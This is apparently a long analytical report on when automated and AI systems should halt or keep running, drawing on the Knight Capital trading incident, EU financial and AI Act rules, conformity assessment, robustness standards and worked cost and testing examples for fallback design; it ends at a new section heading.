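On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the American broker Knight Capital kept running when it should have stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Knight was adding code to the router for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

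In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

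There were plenty of signs of this failure, but Knight's systems raised no alarm. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its main risk monitor generated no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

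The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Elsewhere in the company, some trading strategies did shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits. Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. The team also removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Returning to the previous version is one of the most common backup plans for software, but here it activated Power Peg on those seven servers too, so that all the servers had the fault.

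Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

### Kill functions and trading halts

EU law now requires most of the controls that Knight lacked. The requirements are in MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets out the details for firms that trade by algorithm.

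The best-known control is the *kill functionality*. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. This is a real duty to stop, in a field of law that otherwise focuses on continuity. But cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades or by itself prevent the algorithm from sending new orders. It would not have been enough for Knight, whose orders were turning into trades at 1,500 a second.

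Another control would have suited Knight's case better. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Much like the simple monitors in machinery, this control works even if no one has diagnosed the fault or read an email about it.

Staff must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's pace, about 7,400 trades would still have gone through in five seconds, which is why the regulation also requires limits that block orders before they reach the market. Once a year, firms must test their systems and controls at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's risk monitor couldn't keep up.

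The European Commission also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars of stocks whose prices could move against it. In engineering terms, a halted algorithm reaches a safe state only after someone has sold or hedged its positions.

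MiFID II requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading for all participants for a short time if prices move sharply, a mechanism known as a *circuit breaker*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets organisational requirements for venues. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has proposed rewriting those requirements to include new provisions on circuit breakers. According to Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers*, the aim is for venues to be more consistent in how they set circuit breakers and what they tell the public.

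A trading halt gives people time to find out whether a price fell because of news or a faulty program. But no one can trade during the halt, including an investor who urgently needs to sell.

Even in trading, the duty to stop has limits. Some firms use algorithms as *market makers*, continuously offering to buy and sell. MiFID II requires some of these firms to keep doing so for a specified part of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances. If they all withdrew whenever prices became volatile, other investors would have nobody to trade with when they most needed to.

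Supervisors are starting to apply these rules to AI. ESMA's February briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026) covers controls on orders before they reach the market, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding and that firms don't have to explain departures from it. The existing controls should work reasonably well for a trading model that learns, because a limit on the size or number of orders applies regardless of how the model chose them.

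### Why halting suits trading better than payments

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, but when it stopped, its customers could send their orders to other brokers. A customer whose bank stops making payments usually can't move the money in that account any other way, and using another bank doesn't help if rent is due that day.

The losses also accumulate differently. Each of Power Peg's orders added to the same unwanted position, so every additional minute cost Knight roughly $10 million on average. Stopping Power Peg prevented further losses and harmed hardly anyone. When a fraud model fails, each missed fraud is a separate loss. In the earlier example, stopping all payments would prevent 30 frauds each hour but also delay 59,970 honest payments.

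This argument supports keeping the payment service running, but not every program that takes part in it. If a fault makes a bank's payroll software pay each salary twice, then four times, the software is behaving like Power Peg, and the bank should switch it off at once and send the day's urgent payments another way. The decision depends on whether the program is generating harmful transactions or has only stopped filtering out a small number of them. A bank can usually prepare for both kinds of fault by setting a fixed limit on the total value that any one program may send in an hour.

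The same distinction explains the two-hour recovery limits in DORA's technical standards. One broker's algorithm can stay off for a week, but a central counterparty that stops for a day leaves thousands of firms unsure whether their trades will be completed.

### AI and dependence on a few suppliers

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions, but the law firm adds that this doesn't mean the two frameworks integrate seamlessly. Both points seem right for backup plans. A bank that suspends its credit model under the AI Act can comply with both laws if it processes applications with a tested substitute, but will find this much harder without one.

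The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has examined how they use AI. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. Poor data management weakens one of the few protections against silent failure, because a bank that doesn't check a model's inputs can't notice when one changes. Linklaters also reports that the ECB is interested in possible weaknesses in how banks manage risks from suppliers.

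Those suppliers are a growing concern because many banks now use AI models they didn't build. In November 2024, a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and for 73% of the cloud providers. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could create systemic risk if one of them was disrupted, especially if firms couldn't move quickly to another.

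DORA lets EU authorities supervise such companies directly. They can designate a technology supplier as critical based on how many financial firms depend on it, how important those firms are and how easily they could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it.

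These developers could still be added to the list later, because the European Union requires the authorities to update it every year and to count indirect dependence through subcontractors. If 50 banks use the same model through three different cloud companies, the authorities can count all 50 as dependent on that model's developer. A bank that looks only at its own contracts might conclude that it has three alternatives, even though all three supply the same model.

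The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, which the Treasury designates. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

Supervising a supplier may make an outage less likely, but it doesn't give a bank a second model to switch to. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical function, DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. Connecting to another general-purpose model may take an afternoon, since many suppliers offer similar interfaces. Checking that the new model reads loan documents as accurately as the old one takes much longer, and a bank that skips this step could end up with errors it doesn't notice.

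A bank can do that work in advance by regularly sending a sample of real documents to both models and comparing the answers. It could also keep a smaller model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw it or change it without notice. The smaller model would probably make more mistakes, so the bank might use it only for simple cases and leave the rest to staff. Both options cost money every month, even if the bank never needs the substitute, so a bank that considers its AI supplier reliable will be tempted to skip them.

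## Do the rules favour halting or continuing?

A bank that has no tested substitute for a faulty credit model must either stop using the model or keep relying on it. Which it should do depends partly on which rules apply.

| Rules | Who or what they protect | Usual response to failure | Who decides | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Health, safety, fundamental rights | None fixed, but deployers must suspend a system that may present a risk | Provider in design, deployer in use | Stop button only where appropriate and proportionate |
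| Machinery | People near the machine | Stop | Manufacturer | Power stays on where losing it is dangerous |
| Automated vehicles | Passengers and other road users | Drive on briefly, then stop | Manufacturer, within detailed rules | Trip may continue after a minor fault |
| Medical devices | Patients | Maintain essential performance | Manufacturer | Stop a function that would harm the patient |
| Financial resilience | Customers, firms, markets | Restore the service in a set time | Firm, under supervision | UK firms should generally not restore a service if that increases harm |
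| Algorithmic trading | Orderly markets | Cancel orders, halt the algorithm | Firm or trading venue | Some market makers must keep quoting prices |

Whether the rules favour halting or continuing depends more on who is harmed when the function stops than on the industry. The same bank, for example, must be able to halt its trading algorithms and keep its payments running. The AI Act prescribes neither response, probably because it applies to systems as different as credit models and insulin controllers.

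### The case for halting

Parts of the AI Act support the view that the rules favour halting. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as safe interruption, and the Act includes duties to provide a stop button and suspend risky systems. It has no equally explicit duty to keep a system running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, reports that in four of five documented AI harms, nothing stopped the system. That suggests missing stops are a real problem, although a record of harms will contain few systems that somebody stopped in time.

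Halting generally makes sense only if stopping removes the hazard, a person or system detects the failure, the stop is quick and clean, and nobody depends on the output. Each of these assumptions can be challenged.

Stopping a robot arm usually removes the hazard, but stopping an insulin pump creates a new one. Stopping a credit model prevents further errors but doesn't correct the rejections it has already sent. A defender of halting might count switching the pump to its preset rate as a halt, but this stretches the term because the pump is still delivering insulin.

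*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws a more precise rule from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It argues that an internal fault need not force the whole facility into a single safe state, but that when a protection fails, permission for any operation that relies on it must not silently remain in force. The control system withdraws that permission, and the rest of the facility can carry on.

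The same rule helps with detection. A bank could let its credit model issue scores only on days when an automatic check of the incoming data has finished. If the check crashes, the model stops, even if nobody has noticed the crash. But the rule doesn't help when the check runs normally and misses an error in the data, so a preference for halting gives little protection against silent failures.

Stopping can also be risky. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on backup manoeuvres, warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre can cause a collision when traffic doesn't behave as the planning method assumes. Knight Capital faced a similar problem when it still held unwanted shares after its router stopped.

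Designers can respond by planning the transition as carefully as the final state. The review's formal definition requires a valid fail-safe policy to bring the car to a minimal risk condition in a finite time and satisfy the safety constraints all the way there. *The Law of Stop* proposes a legal counterpart, a limit on what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect. For example, a bank could hold its model's rejections until the evening and send them only if the day's data passed a second check. Applicants would wait a few hours longer, but if the model were stopped at noon, the bank would have no wrong letters to retract.

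The assumption that nobody depends on the output is the weakest of the four. The AI Act treats credit checks as high-risk because they affect access to essential services. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes these as services people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. A bank account or a mortgage qualifies, but a premium credit card doesn't. Halting a mortgage model therefore blocks access that the Act is meant to protect.

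*The Law of Stop* answers this objection by proposing a duty to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the people they serve enough service to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Rules for each sector would set the level, which could be well below normal. According to the study, neither existing continuity law nor AI law imposes such a duty. That seems slightly too strong for banks, which already have to keep critical functions going whatever causes the disruption. But banks largely set their own recovery times and answer to a supervisor for them, whereas they would owe the proposed duty to their customers.

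### The case for continuing

The opposite claim is that resilience means staying in service. Its supporters can cite almost all of financial resilience law, as well as the AI Act, which requires consistent performance and treats backup and fail-safe plans as redundancy. This claim also assumes that a running system is providing the service, that there is something to continue with, that an interruption does more harm than errors, and that people can correct those errors later.

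A credit model that returns 2,000 wrong scores is running, but it isn't providing the service the bank needs. Supporters of continuity can correctly point out that DORA's definition of resilience includes the quality of a service. But that largely supports the case for halting, because a firm that has to maintain quality must be ready to switch off a model that is performing too badly.

A firm also needs a spare that doesn't share the fault, and it has only a limited number of spares. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* distinguishes redundancy, which can keep a protection available after one component fails, from fail-safe logic, which determines what happens when nobody can guarantee the protection any longer. A system designed to continue therefore needs a plan for stopping after its last spare has failed.

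Whether an interruption does more harm than errors depends on the service, and organisations may misjudge this. An outage is obvious, and customers complain within minutes. Wrong decisions affect scattered people who mostly don't know anything went wrong, so managers will tend to overestimate the harm of stopping compared with the harm of continuing. Outages have hidden victims too, such as an applicant who hears nothing for three days, gives up and never complains. A firm can reduce both biases by estimating the two harms in the same units.

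Finally, some errors are easier to reverse than others. A bank that pays a salary twice can usually recover the money, but a wrongly rejected mortgage applicant may have lost the house by the time the bank finds the fault. The bank could log every decision and rerun the affected applications, though this helps only people who still want the loan. During a suspected fault, the bank might therefore keep approving small overdrafts while holding back mortgage rejections.

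### Choosing a response for each use

Both claims depend on the law favouring one response in general. A third view is that the AI Act requires the provider to choose a response for each use and justify that choice through risk management.

A count of the Act's requirements supports this view. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and kept 87. Among others, they excluded statements built on the verb "may", which is the verb used in the sentence on backup and fail-safe plans. Of those 87, only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, and most prescribe processes or documents. AI engineers and researchers classified the requirements, so lawyers might classify some differently, but the general pattern fits a law that mainly requires providers to show their reasoning.

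In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from the technical side. They argue that a provider has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances it should withstand, and how much deviation is tolerable, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. In their examples, a video filter for children should exclude some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, and the owner of a shoplifting detector may accept false alerts to catch most thieves.

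The video filter and the shoplifting detector both lean towards caution when they work normally, but they need different responses when they fail. The filter can reasonably block every video. The detector should switch off and leave the job to staff, because flagging every customer would be useless, and unpleasant for shoppers.

Tamponi and colleagues focus on the quality of predictions, but their question also applies to availability. A bank has a reason to halt a doubtful model if it most needs its credit decisions to be accurate, and a reason to keep using the model if it most needs them by a deadline.

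One objection is that a free choice lets a provider pick the cheapest response and justify it afterwards. Tamponi and colleagues partly share this concern, warning that generic standards leave too much room for arbitrary implementation. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more specific standards for each domain. A credit scoring standard could, for example, require providers to compare a halt with a simpler scoring method. This would narrow the provider's choice without applying the same rule to an insulin controller.

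The third view seems the best reading of the AI Act. It fits some narrower rules less well, because lawmakers who know exactly what kind of machine they are regulating can prescribe the response themselves. For instance, trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders, regardless of their own risk analysis.

### What halting a credit model costs

A justified choice needs some estimate of what each response would cost. All the figures in this example are invented.

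A credit model handles 2,000 applications a day and normally gets 2% of them wrong. A data fault raises the error rate to 12%. Each wrong decision costs 1 unit, and each day's delay costs 0.1 units per application. The bank also has a simple scorecard that adds up points for factors such as income and existing debts. It gets 5% of applications wrong.

| Response on a day with a fault | Calculation | Cost |
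|---|---|---|
| Continue with the model | 2,000 × 0.12 × 1 | 240 |
| Halt for the day | 2,000 × 0.1 | 200 |
| Switch to the scorecard | 2,000 × 0.05 × 1 | 100 |

The scorecard is clearly the best choice, even though it makes more than twice as many errors as the healthy model. Halting comes second, but its figure assumes that the bank later decides all the delayed applications correctly. If the repaired model decides them with its usual 2% error rate, its errors add 40 units, and the totals for halting and continuing are equal.

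The table also assumes that the bank knows about the fault. In practice, it relies on an alarm. Suppose faults occur on 1% of days, and the alarm catches 90% of them but also sounds on 5% of normal days. In 1,000 days, there will be ten faults, of which the alarm catches nine. It will also sound on about 50 of the 990 normal days. When it sounds, the probability of a fault is therefore only about 15%:

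0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

If the bank continues after an alarm while someone checks the data, the expected cost for the day is 0.154 × 240 + 0.846 × 40, or about 71 units. The scorecard still costs 100 and halting 200, so continuing is the cheapest response to an unconfirmed alarm, even though it is the most expensive response to a known fault.

The value of an automatic halt depends on how reliable its alarm is. Over the 1,000 days, a bank that halted at every alarm would pay about 49,600 units, compared with 42,000 if it had no alarm. Switching to the scorecard at every alarm would cost about 43,700, which is also more than having no alarm. The alarm becomes useful when someone checks it before acting. If staff need a quarter of the day to confirm a fault and then switch to the scorecard, the total falls to about 41,100, excluding their wages.

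The bank could also improve the alarm. Halting automatically costs less than continuing only if there is at least an 80% chance of a fault when the alarm sounds. Because faults are so rare, this means the alarm could sound on no more than about one in 440 normal days. Switching automatically to the scorecard requires only a 30% chance of a fault, so the alarm could sound on one in 47 normal days. A bank with a good substitute can therefore act on a much less reliable alarm.

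These results depend heavily on how serious an error is. If a wrong decision cost ten units instead of one, continuing after an alarm would cost about 708 units. Halting would cost 200, or 600 if the later decisions included the usual errors. In that case, the bank should halt at once, even though most alarms are false. Similar reasoning applies to an insulin controller, because a needless switch to the preset rate does little harm and an overdose can kill.

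The totals also don't show who is harmed. A wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant, while a bad loan hurts the bank as well, so a bank that counted only its own losses would get a different answer. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose all 200 extra errors fall among 400 self-employed applicants, so that more than half of them get a wrong decision. If the bank moves only those 400 to the scorecard, the day's total is 52 units, about half the total for moving everyone. The bank can do this only if it measures errors separately for different groups.

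### When two sets of rules apply to the same system

From December 2027, this fault could require an EU bank to suspend a risky model under the AI Act and, if lending is a critical or important function, to restore it quickly under DORA. Neither law appears to specify which duty comes first.

The European Union's 2026 amendments don't settle the matter either, because the Commission's new power to limit duplicate duties doesn't extend to credit scoring. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, contains one example of a rule on overlap. According to springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a copy of the provision, a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provision expressly leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements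 in place.

The AI Act gives banks a few concessions, such as the one on monitoring. Hogan Lovells reports that the European Banking Authority found none for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive requirements. The law firm adds that a bank that meets supervisory requirements doesn't automatically comply with the AI Act.

Official guidance might help a little, though it can't change the wording of a regulation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that the Commission planned to issue guidelines around the third quarter of 2026 on how the Act interacts with other EU laws, such as those on data protection, product safety, online platforms and copyright.

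A bank therefore has to rely on general legal reasoning. Courts usually try to read two laws of equal rank so that people can obey both, and a bank that switches to the scorecard obeys both.

However, the scorecard may itself be a high-risk AI system if developers used machine learning to derive its points from past loans. It would then need to be assessed before the bank had to use it. Rules written entirely by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which makes them convenient as a backup, though they can still be unfair.

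The duties conflict only if the bank has no substitute and too few staff to assess applications by hand. In that case, suspension should probably take priority. The AI Act's duty applies to a specific danger to applicants, whereas the bank chose its own recovery time under DORA, and missing it mainly shows that the bank planned badly. UK guidance explicitly gives suspension priority. But the bank could use the AI Act's definition of risk to argue that a day of extra errors does less harm than a day without loans. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act against banks, so a single authority may be able to weigh both duties.

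DORA is the only one of the two that binds the bank here until December 2027. A backup plan written today will therefore probably focus on getting the model running again, and the bank will need to add cases where it must keep the model off.

### When giving no answer is a harm

In the credit example, each day of delay did the same harm. That is unrealistic for someone who has applied for a benefit and can't pay the rent. They may suffer little harm on the first day of waiting but lose their home on the thirtieth.

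Keeping a system running doesn't guarantee that people get an answer they are entitled to. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 amendments warn that biased tools for assessing permit or licence applications can "effectively prevent certain groups from accessing public services". So a benefits office can deny someone support by leaving a faulty tool on, as well as by switching it off.

A machine's safe state is a physical condition, such as a motor without power. The nearest equivalent for a decision about someone's rights is the decision that applies while the system gives no answer. The authority has to choose that default in advance, because otherwise what happens to the person when the system fails will be accidental.

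A benefits office could keep paying existing recipients and give new applicants a provisional payment. Some people would receive too much, and reclaiming the money months later could push them into debt. The office could limit this risk by capping the amount and writing off small overpayments. It could also have its available staff handle the most urgent cases first, such as applicants facing eviction.

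In asylum cases, the default could be that nobody has to leave the country until an official has decided their claim without the faulty tool. Delay is usually the lesser harm, because a wrongful return can expose a person to persecution, which no later correction can undo. But someone may spend the extra months in a reception centre, separated from their children and unable to plan anything.

*The Law of Stop* proposes a minimum service, which would suit benefits well. It could be, for example, a guaranteed emergency payment within two days. The study also recommends that the supervising authority have its own fallback plan, so that it can act without the systems it may order stopped. This matters if the authority and the benefits office buy their AI from the same supplier.

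Treating every report as true is a fairly simple default for the police tool that looks for false crime reports. A tool that estimates the danger to victims of domestic violence needs more care, because if it stops and the file shows no score, a busy officer may assume that the victim is at low risk. The provider could make the system display a warning in place of the score, and the police could require an officer to call the victim the same day.

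## What conformity assessment can verify

A provider can write in its technical file that an officer will call the victim the same day if the tool gives no score. The system's classification under the AI Act determines whether anyone outside the company checks that promise before the tool goes on sale.

### Who checks a system before sale

The lightest procedure is *internal control*, in which the provider assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of Annex VI, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its planned monitoring after sale match that documentation.

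Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It could therefore ask for a demonstration of a fallback instead of relying on a written description.

AI in a regulated product follows the conformity assessment procedure in that product's own law. A notified body assesses the insulin controller under the medical device rules, while the robot arm is assessed under machinery law alone.

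Most of the sensitive uses in Annex III get no outside check. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex must use internal control. Those points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment (including recruitment), essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

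Under the AI Act itself, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can go to a notified body for assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A public authority may therefore examine a police force's face-recognition software before anyone uses it, but not a tool that marks a victim's report as false.

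Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* shows that the provider of a biometric system may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications from the Commission. If neither exists, the provider must use a notified body. A missing standard therefore brings more scrutiny to face recognition but not to credit scoring, where providers check their own work either way and, without a standard, have no agreed criteria to check it against.

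Lawmakers relied on self-assessment partly because few notified bodies have experience with AI. Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII to the other uses later, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Authorities can demand the technical file after sale, and the provider must keep it for ten years. But they will usually ask for it only when something looks wrong, and people outside the company may never notice a silent failure.

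### What the technical file has to show

Annex IV, which lists the contents of the file, has no heading for fail-safe or backup plans, so the parts of such a plan belong under several other headings. The provider must describe the system's architecture, which would include a spare server or a scorecard, and the human oversight measures, which would include the stop button. The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and its risk management, and include dated, signed test reports and a plan for monitoring after sale.

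If the provider relies on a fallback to make a risk acceptable, the fallback is a risk control and has to appear in the file. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. For the credit model, one threshold might be that the morning data check catches at least 99% of format errors. The provider chooses the figure, but because the figure is written down before testing, the provider can't lower it after a poor result without the change being noticed.

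The file also has to list the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, describe its own solutions in detail. Until a robustness standard exists, every provider has to give the detailed description for robustness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes that the 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", so a start-up's account of its fallback may be short.

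### The missing robustness standard

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. It changes rather little for anyone designing a fallback, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement from two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, says that "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 covers how a company governs, controls and documents its work, and a company can have an excellent procedure for filing test reports without ever having switched on its backup.

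CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went out for public comment in May, comes closer. It covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions and verifying that risk controls work. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two banks with the same model and scorecard could both follow it and set different limits on how many wrong rejections they tolerate during a fault.

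Robustness is now covered in a different document. The Spanish agency AESIA's *Robustness guideline* points to Part 2 of the EN 18229 series, which was correct when the agency wrote it. A comment period on Part 2, which then covered accuracy and robustness, closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 under the title "Transparency". *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, keeps the old title but gives an abstract about transparency and a draft date of January 2027.

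The committee has given accuracy and robustness their own documents, Part 4 and Part 5. DIN dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026 and gives the same date for robustness, with no draft. Even Part 1, on logging, only reached the public comment stage on 28 May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1*.

There is therefore no public draft of Part 5 to consult on fallback. The high-risk rules for credit models and police tools apply from 2 December 2027, just under 16 months after the project began. In that time, the committee has to write a text, collect comments and agree on a final version, and the Commission has to assess it. Some providers will probably have to finish their own assessments before this process ends.

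The nearest thing to a public text is an international draft from ISO/IEC (2025), DIS 24029-3, on statistical tests of robustness. It requires developers to specify at the outset which disturbances a neural network should withstand, set and justify thresholds, and then test each disturbance separately and in meaningful combinations. If the developers later move the network to different hardware, they should check that its robustness hasn't changed.

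These requirements are sensible, but they cover only the network and not the fallback. Testing against them can show that a person detector gets worse in fog, but not that the arm stops when that happens. The draft also applies only to neural networks, and many credit models use other techniques. It isn't a harmonised standard, so following it would bring no presumption of conformity.

### Who can see the standards being written

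Outsiders find it hard to follow the work of the private committees that write these standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public should know whom each expert represents.

In its reply, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and counsellors on the AI committee. They advise on the law and review drafts, but they don't write the standards. The department responsible for AI had earlier told the campaign group that it didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials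 reviewed all the drafts then available. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the risk management draft went to the Commission before the public comment stage.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration and accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness. She publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

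The suggestions aren't binding, but they matter for fallback requirements because a company that sells spare data centre capacity and a charity that advises benefit claimants would probably define a good fallback differently. If the committee's membership isn't public, it is hard to tell whether the committee rejected the charity's view or never discussed it.

### From a plan on paper to a safe system

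"The system has a fallback" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence an assessor can examine | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A plan exists | Technical file, spare equipment, named staff | Whether any of it works |
| The trigger fires | Results of deliberately caused faults | Faults that nobody thought of |
| The switch completes in time | Timed runs under a heavy load | Delays that occur only in live use |
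| The backup performs | Results on past cases with known outcomes | Results on the unusual cases that led to the switch |
| The whole is safe in use | Drills, a reasoned safety argument, monitoring | Rare events and changes in how people behave |

An assessor can settle the first claim in an afternoon by reading documents. The other claims need testing, and each test covers only part of the claim it supports.

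*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed list of checks so far. It breaks the Act's requirements into smaller parts and assigns each part one or more verification methods. Each method is either a *control* (a review of processes, documents and safeguards) or a *test* (a measurement of how the system behaves).

Failover design and human fallback both count as controls. For failover design, the assessor checks that redundant components exist, and for human fallback, that the system has a mechanism for handing over to a person. Stress testing, drift detection and *fault injection* (deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds) count as tests.

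Under this division, assessors check the fallback through paperwork. Human fallback is the only method listed under "Fallback & Fail-safe". A bank would pass if its software could send applications to a loan officer, even if the bank employed only one. The paper's example is an intrusion detector for vehicle networks at the lorry maker Scania. There, the corresponding check on human control is that engineers can override the detector's decisions, which doesn't show whether they would do so in time.

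Some of the tests are less direct than they sound. For drift detection, the assessor confirms that monitoring mechanisms are in place and evaluates behaviour under drift. For fault injection, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested the system this way. An assessor could do much of this by reading the provider's own reports.

Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive or prescriptive, and they see controls and tests as complementary. But they drew mainly on general AI standards, an auditors' manual and the research literature. Their treatment of risk management deliberately leaves out functional safety and medical device standards, which set deadlines for reacting to a fault and limits on how often a safety function may fail. An assessor could fill much of the gap by borrowing from those standards, for example by timing the switch to the backup when checking failover.

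### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a bank injects 300 faults into a copy of its credit system and the data check catches them all. The check may still miss other faults, and the bank can use simple statistics to estimate how many.

Let *p* be the probability that the check misses a fault. The probability that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 3/*n*, this would be about 0.05, so a perfect record would occur only one time in 20. After a perfect record, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that

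*p* < 3/*n* (approximately)

With 300 faults, the limit is 1%. If the check had missed one of them, the limit would be about 1.6%, and the bank would need roughly 470 faults in total, with no further misses, to get back to 1%.

The trials have to be independent. Software usually gives the same response to the same input, so corrupting the same field in the same way 300 times counts as one trial. The bank has to vary the day, the field, the size of the error and the share of applicants affected.

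The result also applies only to the kind of fault that the bank injected. Testing with 300 missing files doesn't show what happens when a file arrives complete but has monthly incomes in the annual column. If a provider reports "300 faults, all caught" without describing the faults, an assessor can't tell which kinds the result covers.

This kind of testing soon becomes impractical for rare and dangerous failures. At safety integrity level 3, a continuously working safety function must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. A manufacturer would have to run it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure to demonstrate that rate. A thousand robot arms could collect those hours in about three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same software in similar conditions, and any update that affected the function would restart the count.

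For relays and valves, engineers avoid this problem by calculating from the parts' known failure rates. Nobody has such figures for a trained model's mistakes, which is another reason to put a simple, easily tested monitor in charge of the arm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

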